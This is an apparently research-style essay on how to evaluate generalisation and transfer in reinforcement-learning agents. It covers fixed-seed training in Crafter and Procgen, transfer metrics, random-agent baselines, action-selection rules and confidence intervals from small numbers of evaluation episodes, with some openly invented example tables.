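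The Procgen experiment closest to a fixed-seed test used a fixed sequence of levels. Every episode began on the same level, and the agent advanced only by completing the current one. Agents rarely got past the twentieth level. In most games they became competent at the early levels, but when Cobbe and colleagues put the levels in random order, the scores showed that the agents had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution".

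If their Crafter map never changed, Ferrao and Cunha's agents had even less variety than this. If it changed every episode, the agents also went through a fixed sequence of maps, but they did not have to complete one map to reach the next. That setup is much closer to training on a set of hundreds or thousands of levels.

Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), using NetHack, a dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monsters and items. They trained agents on limited sets of level seeds and tested them on 100 other seeds. The test score rose each time the number of training seeds increased, and the gap between training and test scores was narrow from about 1,000 training seeds. Most of Cobbe and colleagues' games needed more, perhaps because one NetHack seed generates a whole dungeon. The figure of 1,000 therefore can't be applied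 to Crafter, for which none of these studies measured an equivalent.

Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) studied agents that explore for an intrinsic reward, which makes their work more relevant to C-BET. Their method, RIDE, rewards actions that greatly change the agent's internal representation of its surroundings, and gives less reward for states the agent has already visited in the same episode. They compared it with three other intrinsic rewards: Count, which rewards rarely visited states; RND, which rewards observations that a network has not yet learned to process; and ICM, which rewards outcomes the agent failed to predict. In one MiniGrid task, plain IMPALA learned nothing when the maze changed every episode but solved the task when the maze stayed the same.

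They also trained agents without a task reward in a chain of ten rooms, either keeping one layout throughout or generating a new one for every episode. The table shows the furthest room each agent reached within 200 steps.

| Intrinsic reward | Same layout every episode | New layout every episode |
|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 10th | 10th |
| Count | 9th | 4th |
| RND | 9th | 3rd |
| ICM | 6th | 2nd |

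An agent acting at random never left the first room. Exploring one layout successfully is thus poor evidence that a method produces agents that explore well in general. Raileanu and Rocktäschel's results show that varied layouts are harder to learn from, but they did not test how well agents trained on the single layout would do on new ones.

### Newer results from small sets of levels

In *Leveraging weights signals* (November 2025), Moulin, Elbers and colleagues trained each of their MiniGrid agents on one level of SimpleCrossing, in which the agent must find the gaps in the walls between it and the goal. They then measured the agent's mean reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, on 1,000 levels it had not seen. They wanted a wide range of scores, including 0, to train a second network that predicts from an agent's weights alone how well it will generalise. They expected that training on several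 levels would bunch the scores around the average. Some agents did not generalise at all and others did noticeably better, but the paper only plots the scores and gives no figures for the spread.

Evaluation noise alone does not explain the differences, because the predicted scores correlated strongly with the measured ones, at 0.94 for the better of two predictors. Agents trained on one level can therefore score equally well on their training level but very differently on other levels. The study does not establish whether this spread comes from the choice of level, chance in the training runs, or both.

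SimpleCrossing has few possible layouts, so different level seeds could easily repeat a training level. Moulin and colleagues dealt with this by adding small random variations to the observations, so that the agent had never seen exactly the same input before. But this noise doesn't change the maze or the route through it, so some of the measured generalisation may be tolerance of noise. Comparing the layouts directly and dropping the repeats would have been a better test of generalisation to new levels.

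What an agent does during training also affects what it learns from a given set of levels. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues tested this in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) using imitation learning, in which a network copies recorded play instead of learning from reward. People played 200 levels each of Procgen's Maze and Heist. Some could see the entire level, while the "blindfolded" experts saw only the area immediately around the character and had to search for the goal. The networks saw the full image in both cases, so only the behaviour they copied differed.

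Both kinds of network scored close to the maximum on the 200 training levels. On new levels, the networks that copied blindfolded players kept improving during training, while the scores of those that copied ordinary players declined. In a smaller Maze experiment with 100 training levels, where reaching the cheese is worth 10 points, networks trained on blindfolded players' recordings averaged 6.37 on new mazes, compared with 3.35 for those trained on ordinary recordings. The blindfolded players had taken longer routes and so supplied more data, but adding ordinary recordings to at least match the number of steps raised the second group's average only to 3.65.

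Zisselman and colleagues give a bound on the error on new levels. One of its terms grows with √(I/m), where m is the number of training levels and I measures how much the expert's behaviour relies on information about the particular level. Halving I reduces this term as much as doubling m. For example, an expert who sees a whole maze takes the shortest path, which the network can copy by memorising where to go in each maze. An expert who has to search relies less on the particular maze, because the search procedure works in any maze.

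Reinforcement-learning agents can also learn more from the same levels. In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) built a network that learns to ignore most of the image. It divides the image into parts, selects which parts may influence which others, and is trained to keep only about 5% of the possible paths from input to decision. They trained this network and an ordinary image-processing network with PPO on 200 levels per game, then tested both on 100 new levels. The scores below are means over ten training runs. The last column, from the Procgen paper by Cobbe and colleagues, gives the score of a policy trained without seeing the screen, as a measure of what is trivially achievable.

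| Game (maximum) | Ordinary network: training / new levels | Sparse network: training / new levels | Policy that sees nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish (40) | 9.7 / 2.4 | 26.5 / 21.6 | 1 |
| Dodgeball (19) | 6.9 / 2.2 | 13.2 / 11.0 | 1.5 |
| CoinRun (10) | 9.8 / 8.9 | 9.5 / 8.8 | 5 |
| Heist (10) | 7.4 / 2.0 | 8.4 / 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Maze (10) | 9.3 / 4.7 | 9.8 / 5.4 | 5 |

The gains in BigFish and Dodgeball are very large, so the results from 2019 and 2020 are not fixed limits on what agents can learn from 200 levels. In Maze, both networks almost always solved the training levels, but on new ones the ordinary network did no better than a policy that receives no visual input, and the sparse network did only slightly better. Horsch and colleagues think the results differ because good decisions in Maze require more of the image. In Dodgeball, a player can mostly react to what is nearby, while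 a route through a maze depends on nearly all of the image.

### One large world through a small window

If nearby surroundings matter most, an agent might learn more from one large world than the phrase "one level" suggests. A Crafter map has 4,096 cells, and the player sees a window nine cells wide and seven high, which fits inside the map in 3,248 positions. An agent that wanders around one map therefore meets trees, water, caves and animals in many arrangements. The windows overlap heavily, though, and only about 65 would fit on the map without sharing cells.

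A view centred on the agent may also help it generalise. In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained agents to follow instructions in a room on a nine-by-nine grid. The agents learned to lift ten objects but practised putting only three of them on a bed, and were then tested on putting the other seven there. Agents that saw the whole room from a fixed viewpoint succeeded in 40% of test trials. Agents that saw a five-by-five window that moved with them succeeded in 60%, close to the 63% achieved in a three-dimensional version.

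The likely reason is that an object to the agent's right looks the same in a centred view wherever the agent stands, so the network can learn one response instead of one for each location. Crafter's view also moves with the player, but applying Hill and colleagues' result to a fixed Crafter map is an inference. They tested new combinations of familiar actions and objects, with five training runs per condition, and did not test new maps.

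A small window does not prevent memorisation if the agent has a memory, because a few distinctive views can be enough to recognise a maze and recall the way. Agents in RandomMazes, which have a memory, also see only a nine-by-nine window of cells centred on themselves. After training on a thousand mazes, which contain roughly 240,000 cells, as many as 59 Crafter maps, they solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones. DreamerV3 also carries information from one step to the next, so it could learn its way around a Crafter map in the same manner.

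The agent would have had plenty of time to memorise a single map, since a million steps come to about 244 per cell. Crafter's default seeding would spread those steps over at least 100 maps, leaving at most about 2.4 per cell. Memorising the terrain would then be far less useful, because the agent would not return to it.

The best evidence for transfer from one place is C-BET's success in unfamiliar Habitat scenes after pre-training in a single apartment. The blindfolded-expert experiment also supports transfer, since agents that copied people who had to search did better on new levels than agents that copied people who knew where to go. Neither experiment directly tests the Crafter case, because the agents in Habitat moved through scanned buildings without having to gather or make anything, and the blindfolded experts were people with a goal, playing many levels.

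Exploring one large Crafter map without a task could plausibly teach an agent some habits that work anywhere, such as approaching trees and interacting with whatever is in front of it. It could also teach the agent where things are on that map, which is useless on the next one. How much of each it learns probably depends on the intrinsic reward. C-BET rewards rare states as well as rare changes, and on a fixed map an agent can get part of that reward by learning the route to a remote corner. A frozen agent that had mostly learned routes would cause far fewer kinds of change on a new map than on its old one, while an agent with general habits would cause about as many on both.

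## What to compare the score with

Suppose an agent explores Crafter for a million steps, trains on the game itself for another million and then averages a return of 6.0 on new maps. In the Crafter paper, Hafner gives mean returns of 14.3 for human experts and 2.1 for an agent that acts at random, so 6.0 is better than random play and much worse than expert play. The score does not show whether the exploration helped, or whether exploring one map was as useful as exploring many. To find out, the experimenter has to test the agent in other places and train other agents for comparison.

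### Four comparisons

The figures in this table are invented. The agent was pre-trained on one level for 1 million steps, then trained on varied levels for another 1 million. Its mean return on held-out levels is 6.0.

| Compared with | Mean return | What the comparison isolates | Verdict on the 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent on its pre-training level | 6.2 | Familiarity with the level (the generalisation gap) | The agent plays new levels almost as well as the familiar one |
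| An agent that trained on the task from scratch for 2 million steps | 6.6 | The benefit of pre-training | Pre-training was a worse use of a million steps than practice |
| An agent that pre-trained on varied levels | 6.9 | The cost of fixing the level seed | Pre-training on a single level cost 0.9 points |
| An agent that acts at random | 2.0 | Chance | The agent has learned something |

All four conclusions can be true at once. An experimenter who ran only the first and last comparisons would report a success, while one who ran only the second would give up on pre-training. That would be a mistake, because in the third comparison pre-training on varied levels beat training from scratch by 0.3.

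Each comparison works only if nothing else changes. The training level may be unusually easy or hard, so the random agent should play it too before the gap between the trained agent's scores on that level and on new levels is interpreted. If the trained agent averages 6.2 on the training level and 6.0 on new ones, while the random agent averages 2.6 and 2.0, the trained agent's lead over chance is 3.6 on the training level and 4.0 on new ones, so the gap changes sign. The gap is also more informative when measured before the agent starts practising the task, since a million steps on varied levels would probably shrink it anyway.

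The agent trained from scratch should have the same size and structure as the pre-trained one. A DreamerV3 control with a single world model and policy network would differ from the Crafter study's transfer agent in structure as well as pre-training.

Only a comparison with an agent pre-trained on varied levels isolates the effect of fixing the seed. Both agents should get the same intrinsic reward and the same number of steps. If Ferrao and Cunha's "fixed seed" gave a new map every episode, they unintentionally ran this control and did not pre-train an agent on a single map.

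Ferrao and Cunha report none of the four comparisons for their Crafter transfer agents. Their graph of the task phase shows only agents with C-BET pre-training. A separate graph shows agents that learned Crafter from scratch, but these trained for 1 million steps, half the transfer agents' total.

Scores from other papers make poor controls. Ferrao and Cunha report that their DreamerV3 agents, trained from scratch, scored below the 11.7 that DreamerV3's inventors reported in Crafter. They think this was probably because their hardware limited how much the agents could train on imagined play. If they had used the published 11.7 as their control, they could not have separated the effect of pre-training from the effect of weaker hardware. Hafner's 2.1 for random play is safer to borrow, because a random agent has no settings to tune.

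### Measuring transfer while the agent learns

When the agent keeps learning in the test environment, the result is a curve, and there are several ways to compare two curves. Here are invented ones for the same experiment:

| Steps of task practice | 0 | 250,000 | 500,000 | 750,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained on one level | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| From scratch | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

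Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, describe the usual measures:

- The *jumpstart* is the difference in return before any practice, here 1.0.
- The *time to threshold* is how long an agent takes to reach a chosen return. The pre-trained agent first exceeds 4 at 250,000 steps and the other at 750,000.
- *Asymptotic performance* is the return an agent finally settles at. Neither curve has levelled off, so the lead of 1.0 after a million steps is only a stand-in for it.
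- *Total reward* is the area under the curve.

Since experimenters evaluate the agent only now and then, they have to estimate the area from separate points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula, which joins the points with straight lines:

area = Σ_k (m_k + m_{k+1}) / 2 × (t_{k+1} − t_k),

where m_k is the mean return at evaluation k and t_k is the number of steps so far. Dividing by the million steps gives an average return of 5.0 for the pre-trained agent and 3.75 for the other, so the area between the curves corresponds to an average lead of 1.25.

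Taylor and Stone also define a *transfer ratio*, the difference between the areas divided by the area without transfer. In the example it is 1.25/3.75, or 33%. They warn that the ratio changes if the game adds a constant to every return. With one extra point per episode, the same two agents would have a ratio of 1.25/4.75, or 26%. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same name for a different measure, the final return with transfer divided by the final return without it, which would be 1.2 here.

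Each of these measures can mislead. The jumpstart does not measure learning at all, and in the Crafter study the untrained task network would distort it. The time to threshold depends on the threshold chosen. The pre-trained agent needs a third as many steps as the scratch agent to pass 4, but half as many to pass 5.5, which the scratch agent does at 1.5 million steps. Final return does not show differences in speed. The area depends on when the experiment stops, since a slow learner that ends slightly higher will eventually overtake a fast one. Taylor and Stone therefore recommend reporting several measures together.

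### Counting the steps of pre-training

The curves above start at zero, as if pre-training were free. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, call this the *weak* transfer setting. In the *strong* setting, the experimenter counts the earlier steps too, for example by shifting the pre-trained agent's curve to the right. Shifted by a million steps, the invented curve looks much worse:

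| Total steps | 1 million | 1.25 million | 1.5 million | 1.75 million | 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained on one level | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| From scratch | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.6 |

The pre-trained agent led throughout when its pre-training steps were left out, but it never leads once they are counted. Whether to count them depends on the claim. To show that anything carries over from one level to others, the pre-trained agent only has to beat an agent with the same amount of task practice. To show that pre-training is worth doing, it has to beat an agent with the same total number of training steps, unless several tasks will share the pre-training. If ten tasks share it, each is charged with only 100,000 pre-training steps. By that count, the pre-trained agent passes a return of 4 after 350,000 steps, compared with 750,000 for the agent trained from scratch.

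The choice of accounting reverses the result in a recent study. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards, each with three kinds of world model. The agents first explored Craftax-Classic for 5 million steps without a task. The researchers then kept the world model and the stored experience, replaced the task policy with an untrained one, trained the new policy briefly inside the frozen world model, and let the agent practise the game for 500,000 steps.

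The best combination used DreamerV3 and a reward called Never Give Up, which is high when a state is new both within the episode and over the agent's lifetime. After the 500,000 steps, its return was 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent trained from scratch. The scratch agent needed about 3.11 million steps to reach 15.8, which Keller and colleagues report as a 6.22-fold saving in task practice.

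That factor leaves out the 5 million steps of exploration, as stated in an appendix. With those included, the pre-trained agent took 5.5 million steps to reach a return that the scratch agent reached in 3.11 million. The 15.8 also comes from an agent that always took its most probable action, whereas the scratch agent's learning curve comes from one that sampled its actions. And Never Give Up with DreamerV3 was the best of 72 combinations, so some of its lead may be luck. A return of 15.8 against 5.9 is still strong evidence that something useful carried over from pre-training.

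Keller and colleagues also ran a control that could be used in the fixed-seed test. One of their agents gathered its pre-training experience by acting at random, then learned from it in the same way as the others. Comparing the other agents with this one separates the benefit of the intrinsic reward from the benefit of having any experience. When they tested the agents in Craftax before any practice on the task, many of the intrinsic rewards did no better than random exploration.

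They found that in Craftax, increasing training inside the frozen world model from 5,000 to 50,000 updates raised the agents' initial return (the jumpstart) but lowered their return after practice. They suggest that the longer training commits the policy to what the world model has already learned, which is only part of the game.

### Controlled transfer in Crafter

*Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (Walker, Vértes and colleagues, 2023) reports a Crafter experiment with better controls than the fixed-seed study. The model-based agent was a version of MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to search through possible sequences of actions. The model-free agent used as much of the same network as possible. Both explored for 150 million steps with the RND reward, then practised for 1 million steps with only Crafter's own reward. The experimenters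 also swapped pre-trained weights between the two agents.

| Pre-training | Task practice | Return after 1 million steps of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Model-based | 12.7 |
| Model-free | Model-based | 9.3 |
| Model-free | Model-free | 6.9 |
| Model-based | Model-free | 5.0 |
| None | Model-based | 8.5 |

Pre-training raised the model-based agent's return from 8.5 to 12.7. The results don't show whether it helped the model-free agent, because the only agent trained from scratch was model-based. Walker and colleagues also reset parts of the pre-trained network before the practice phase to find out which ones mattered. Resetting the parts that predict the game's dynamics lowered the return, and also resetting the exploration policy lowered it further, so both kinds of knowledge had carried over.

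The budget excludes the 150 million steps of exploration, and Walker and colleagues include no agent trained from scratch for 151 million steps. This does little harm to their conclusions because they wanted to compare kinds of agent, but the 12.7 is not evidence that pre-training saves steps overall.

In two robot experiments, pre-training had effects that the final score alone would not show. In RoboDesk, where a robot arm handles the same objects in both phases, pre-training made the model-based agent learn faster but did not raise its final success rate. In Meta-World, where the objects changed, the pre-trained agent had a small advantage during the first 20 million of about 85 million frames.

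Walker and colleagues suspect that transfer was stronger in Crafter than in RoboDesk partly because Crafter's levels varied throughout pre-training, but they did not test this. Repeating the Crafter experiment with one fixed level would test it and also provide the most important comparison for the fixed-seed test.

### The random floor and the action rule

The random agent is the easiest of the four controls to run, and it can change how the other results should be interpreted. Keshari (2026) argues in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that experimenters should always report a *random floor* for both the training levels and the held-out levels. The random floor is the mean return of an agent that chooses uniformly at random among the available actions.

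Keshari trained agents with PPO on eight Procgen games, using 200 training levels and 100 held-out levels per game. Each game had six training runs of 8 million steps, three with each of two network designs. Keshari then froze the agents and tested each one twice, once sampling actions from its policy and once always taking the most probable action (*greedy* play). Every agent played 384 episodes per action rule on each set of levels, and the random agent played the same levels in the same code. The table gives mean returns on held-out levels. The last column is the gap under sampling.

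| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Most probable action | Gap (sampled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 |

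In Miner, the same trained networks scored five times the floor when they sampled their actions and half the floor when they played greedily. All six runs showed the same pattern. An experimenter who tested only greedy play would conclude that training had made the agents worse. In FruitBot, however, greedy play scored higher in all six runs, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

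Greedy play can do worse than chance if the agent gets stuck. Suppose a boulder blocks the way to the left, and the agent's policy there is 40% left, 30% up and 30% right. Greedy play always picks left, so it pushes against the boulder until time runs out. An agent that samples from the policy has about a 1% chance of choosing left five times in a row. This is consistent with Ghosh and colleagues' argument for randomness on unfamiliar levels.

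Keshari also tested whether duplicate actions explain the low returns of greedy play. Procgen offers 15 actions in every game, but many have the same effect. In Miner, for example, three actions move the player left. If the policy gives each of those 20% and moving up 25%, greedy play moves up, even though the policy gives moving left 60% in total. Keshari added together the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the largest, but returns did not improve. They stayed below the floor in Miner and Heist and fell from 3.57 to 2.71 in CoinRun. Getting stuck is therefore the likelier cause, though the experiment does not prove it, because some actions are equivalent only in certain situations.

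The duplicate actions also make it less reliable to judge whether training has worked by a policy's *entropy*, −Σ p ln p, as researchers often do. Entropy is 0 when the agent is certain of its next action and 2.71 when it gives all 15 actions equal probability, so a high value looks like indecision. Six of the eight games had an entropy above 2.0, the cut-off Keshari chose, yet in four of those six the agents were clearly better than random on held-out levels. Between 32% and 66% of the entropy came from spreading probability over actions that do the same thing. Comparing the return with the floor is a more direct check of whether training has worked.

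Few researchers seem to choose the action rule deliberately. Keshari read the published code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven of them tested on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of their policy-gradient agents, the family that includes PPO. Nine of the eleven sampled by default, because the line of code that runs the evaluation doesn't specify an action rule. Six of the eleven also reported a running average of test episodes collected during training, which mixes several versions of the policy. Keshari did not compare these results with tests of a single frozen agent, and does not claim that any published figure is wrong. Ferrao and Cunha's paper gives the number and frequency of evaluation episodes, but not the action rule.

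### A large gap with nothing transferred

Heist is the clearest example of why it helps to compare a score with a random agent's. The player must collect keys, open locks and reach a gem, and scores 10 points for finishing a level and nothing otherwise. After 8 million training steps, trained agents that sampled their actions finished about 29% of held-out levels, while the random agent finished about 32%.

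Keshari then trained twelve new agents on Heist for 25 million steps. Their mean return on training levels was 6.94, far above the floor of 3.54. On held-out levels it was 3.00, still no better than the floor of 3.15. What the agents had learned helped them only on the training levels. The gap of 3.94 alone does not show this, because returns of 10 on training levels and 6.06 on held-out levels would give the same gap but would mean that a good deal of the learning had transferred.

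The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, which may partly explain the higher training score. But the held-out result does not seem unique to Keshari's agents. Horsch and colleagues trained an ordinary network that averaged 2.0 on new Heist levels, also below Keshari's floor, although the levels were different.

Even a reliable difference between two gaps may be weak evidence about generalisation. In the longer Heist runs, one network design had a gap 1.06 points smaller than the other, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But both designs scored close to the floor on held-out levels, so neither had learned a transferable skill.

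### A small gap with little learned

An agent that plays equally badly on training and test levels has a small gap, as Kirk and colleagues noted, and this happened in two of Keshari's games. In CoinRun the gap was only 0.02, but the agents finished just 57% of levels in both sets, while the best agents in the CoinRun paper finished 98%. In BossFight the gap was 0.34, with returns of 1.70 and 1.36 out of a maximum of 13. Cobbe and colleagues also found that some gaps in their Procgen results were small only because the agents did poorly on both training and test levels.

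The gap can grow even as an agent improves. In StarPilot, Keshari's agents had no measurable gap after 8 million steps and a gap of 2.11 in the runs of 25 million steps. Their return on held-out levels rose from 18.35 to 27.87, so choosing the agent with the smaller gap would mean choosing the worse one.

Beating the random floor is a low bar, too. The Procgen paper uses a stricter one in its formula for putting different games on a common scale:

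normalised return = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

R is the agent's mean return, R_max is roughly the best achievable return, and R_min is the score of the policy that sees nothing, from the last section's table. In CoinRun, R_min is 5 and R_max is 10. The coin is always at the far right, so a policy that sees nothing can probably learn to keep running and jumping in that direction. Keshari's agents have a normalised return of (5.72 − 5)/(10 − 5), or 0.14, on held-out levels, and the random agent has −0.34. In Dodgeball, the trained agents clearly beat the random one but have a normalised return of −0.02, so they did no better than a policy that sees nothing.

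Keshari acknowledges that the floor marks only the bottom of the scale, and only weakly. The agents were also weak, with an average normalised return of 0.19 on held-out levels after 8 million steps. Keshari's training program omitted the usual rescaling of rewards and ran fewer copies of the game at once than is standard, which may have held the agents back. The experiments covered one algorithm and half of Procgen's games, at the easy setting. With six runs per game, the results for BigFish and BossFight were too uncertain to show that those agents scored above the floor. Stronger agents tend to have more decisive policies, so the action rule may matter less for them, but they would still need checking, since measuring the floor takes only minutes.

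In Crafter, an agent that has only explored may well have low returns on both sets of levels. Hafner tested two agents that learned from intrinsic rewards alone. Plan2Explore had a mean return of 2.1, the same as random play, and an agent using RND had 0.7. If Ferrao and Cunha's agents were similar at the end of pre-training, their returns would be low on both the familiar map and new ones, and the gap would be close to zero whether or not their exploration carried over. To detect transfer at that stage, the experimenter would have to count the kinds of change the agents cause, as in the last section, and compare the result with a random agent's.

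## What a few evaluation episodes can show

Ferrao and Cunha scored their Crafter agents on eight episodes at a time. Each score estimates J(π), the agent's mean return over all the levels the generator can produce. Eight episodes leave this estimate quite uncertain, even for a single trained agent. The likely error depends on how much the agent's return varies between levels and between plays of the same level.

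### New levels and repeated plays

The return from one episode has three parts: the agent's overall mean J, an amount *a* by which this level is better or worse than average for the agent, and an amount *e* that comes from play randomness. Let s_level be the standard deviation of *a* across levels and s_play the typical standard deviation of *e* within a level. A tester draws L levels at random and plays each one K times, which gives LK returns. Their mean is J, plus the average of L independent values of *a*, plus the average of LK independent values of *e*. Averaging n independent values divides their variance by n, and the variances of unrelated parts add up, so

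variance of the mean = s_level²/L + s_play²/(LK).

The standard error is the square root of this. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) treats robot testing similarly, estimating mean performance over a distribution of environments and counting each sampled environment as one independent observation.

Extra plays shrink only the second term. With invented values of 3 for s_level and 4 for s_play, a tester could spend eight episodes in these ways:

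| Levels | Plays of each | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 9/8 + 16/8 = 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 9/4 + 16/8 = 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 9/2 + 16/8 = 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 9/1 + 16/8 = 11 | 3.3 |

Even a million plays of one level would leave a standard error of 3.0, because they provide no information about the agent's return on other levels. The tester also could not detect this problem from the returns, since returns from one level vary only through play randomness. With eight plays of one level, the usual calculation would give a standard error of about 4/√8, or 1.4, when the true figure is 3.3. If the agent always takes its most probable action and the level is deterministic, all eight returns are identical and the calculated standard error is zero.

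*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured a close equivalent of replaying levels, using a language model and GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with many variants of each template. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. About three quarters of the variance lay between templates, so further variants of the same template added little information. In the ten-template design, a 95% interval that treated the 100 problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time. Replaying a level is even more repetitive, since variants of a maths problem differ from each other.

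### Passing eight times out of eight

Some tasks are pass-or-fail, such as reaching the goal in a maze. Suppose an agent passes all eight of its test levels, drawn at random and played once each. An agent with a true success rate of 63% would pass all eight 2.5% of the time, since 0.63⁸ is about 0.025. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval therefore runs from 63% to 100%. If the agent passes four of the eight, the interval runs from 16% to 84%.

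The familiar alternative is the observed success rate p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) and n is the number of episodes. A third method, the Wilson interval, also uses a normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate success rate instead of the observed one.

| Passes | Normal formula | Exact | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 15% to 85% | 16% to 84% | 22% to 78% |
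| 6 of 8 | 45% to 105% | 35% to 97% | 41% to 93% |
| 8 of 8 | 100% to 100% | 63% to 100% | 68% to 100% |

With eight episodes, the normal formula gives an upper limit above 100% after six passes and an interval of zero width after eight. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions to find out how often different intervals contained the true success rate. Normal intervals contained it too rarely, and even with 100 questions the nominal 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the observed results, also contained it too rarely. The exact interval was wider than necessary. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

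Eight results are too few to be informative with any of these methods, and two more episodes would help only slightly. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which tests generated robot policies in groups of ten trials, gives a Wilson interval of 72% to 100% when all ten succeed.

Comparing two agents is even harder. Suppose one agent passes eight of eight levels and another passes four of eight. If the four failures fell at random among the sixteen episodes, all four would belong to the same agent 7.7% of the time, so this result would not establish that the agents differ by the usual 5% standard.

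### Eight worlds in Craftax

The size of the error in returns depends on s_level and s_play, which few papers report. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) give enough detail in *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* to estimate both for Craftax. They trained agents for about two billion steps with a curriculum that adjusts what the agent practises, then tested each agent on the same 1,024 worlds, ten times per world. The three main agents had a mean return of 46.7.

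To calculate each agent's standard error, Zhu and colleagues averaged the ten returns from each world and divided the standard deviation of those averages by √1,024, which is 32. The standard errors were 0.189, 0.190 and 0.198, and multiplying them by 32 gives standard deviations of 6.1, 6.1 and 6.3. These are slightly larger than s_level because averaging ten plays doesn't remove all the randomness between plays. Single returns must vary even more, since no averaging has reduced that randomness.

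If a tester had played only eight of these worlds, once each, the standard error would have been at least 6.1/√8, or about 2.1. The 95% interval would be about plus or minus 5 around a mean near 47, using a multiplier of about 2.36 instead of 1.96 because the tester must also estimate the spread from those eight values. This calculation uses figures from Zhu and colleagues, who did not run an eight-world test. Their curriculum agents beat agents trained in the ordinary way by 4.8 points on average, a difference that an eight-world test of one agent from each group could easily miss.

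The true margin is probably wider than 5. For sixteen of their agents, Zhu and colleagues also report the mean return from a single play of each world, which typically differs from the ten-play mean by 0.23. Both means cover the same worlds, so the difference should come from play randomness. Because the single play is also one of the ten, the typical difference should equal s_play × √(0.9/1,024). That makes s_play about 7.9, although with only sixteen differences it could be anywhere from about 6 to 12. Removing play randomness from the 6.1 leaves an s_level of about 5.6, and combining s_level with s_play gives a spread of about 9.7 for single returns. On these estimates, eight worlds played once each would give a standard error of 3.4 and an interval of about plus or minus 8.

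The spread also depends on the agent. Across all 37 saved agents that Zhu and colleagues tested, the standard deviation of the ten-play averages ranged from about 4.4 to 7.6. None of these numbers apply directly to Crafter, where even an agent that unlocked every achievement would have a return of only about 22. Estimating the spread there would require the individual returns from the Crafter study's test episodes.

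### Skewed returns

The multiplier of 2.36 comes from Student's t distribution and relies on the mean of the eight returns being roughly normal. Returns are often far from normal. Suppose an agent earns 100 on the 5% of levels where treasure lies near the start and nothing on the rest, so its true mean is 5. Eight random levels include no such level 66% of the time. All eight returns are then 0, and the interval is 0 to 0. If the eight include one treasure level, the sample mean is 12.5.

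Confidence intervals from small samples can also be inaccurate when the distribution is less extreme. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) gives an example of a skewed distribution for which the distribution of the sample mean is still visibly skewed with 80 observations. For exponential data, where small values are common and large ones rare, the best interval that *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) considers needs about 101 observations before its error rate on each side is within 10% of the intended rate, and the next best needs about 220. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) concludes that nobody can say how many observations the t interval needs without knowing the distribution, and warns against relying on it with fewer than 30.

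Some intervals are valid for any distribution with a known range, but they can be very wide. The best known comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of (b − a) × √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) on one side, where a and b are the lowest and highest possible returns and α is the accepted chance of error. Craftax returns go up to 226, so with n = 8 worlds and α = 0.025 on each side, the margin is about 108 points, which is useless for a mean near 47. Phan and colleagues prove that their bound is never wider than Hoeffding's at ordinary confidence levels and that it matches the exact interval for pass-or-fail results. It still has to allow for rare, very high returns that a small sample may have missed.

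With only eight returns, reporting all eight is more informative than reporting a mean and an error bar, because readers can see whether one lucky level produced most of the score. Testing on more levels is better still. Bowyer and colleagues were concerned with benchmarks whose questions are costly to write, but a level generator can supply new levels indefinitely, and the tester pays only for computing time.

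### Averaging over a changing agent

Each point on the curves in the Crafter study averages 160 episodes, because smoothing over 200,000 steps combines 20 evaluations of eight episodes each. If the agent had stopped learning and every episode used a new level, smoothing would divide the standard error by √20, or about 4.5. In the invented example above, the standard error would fall from 1.8 to 0.4.

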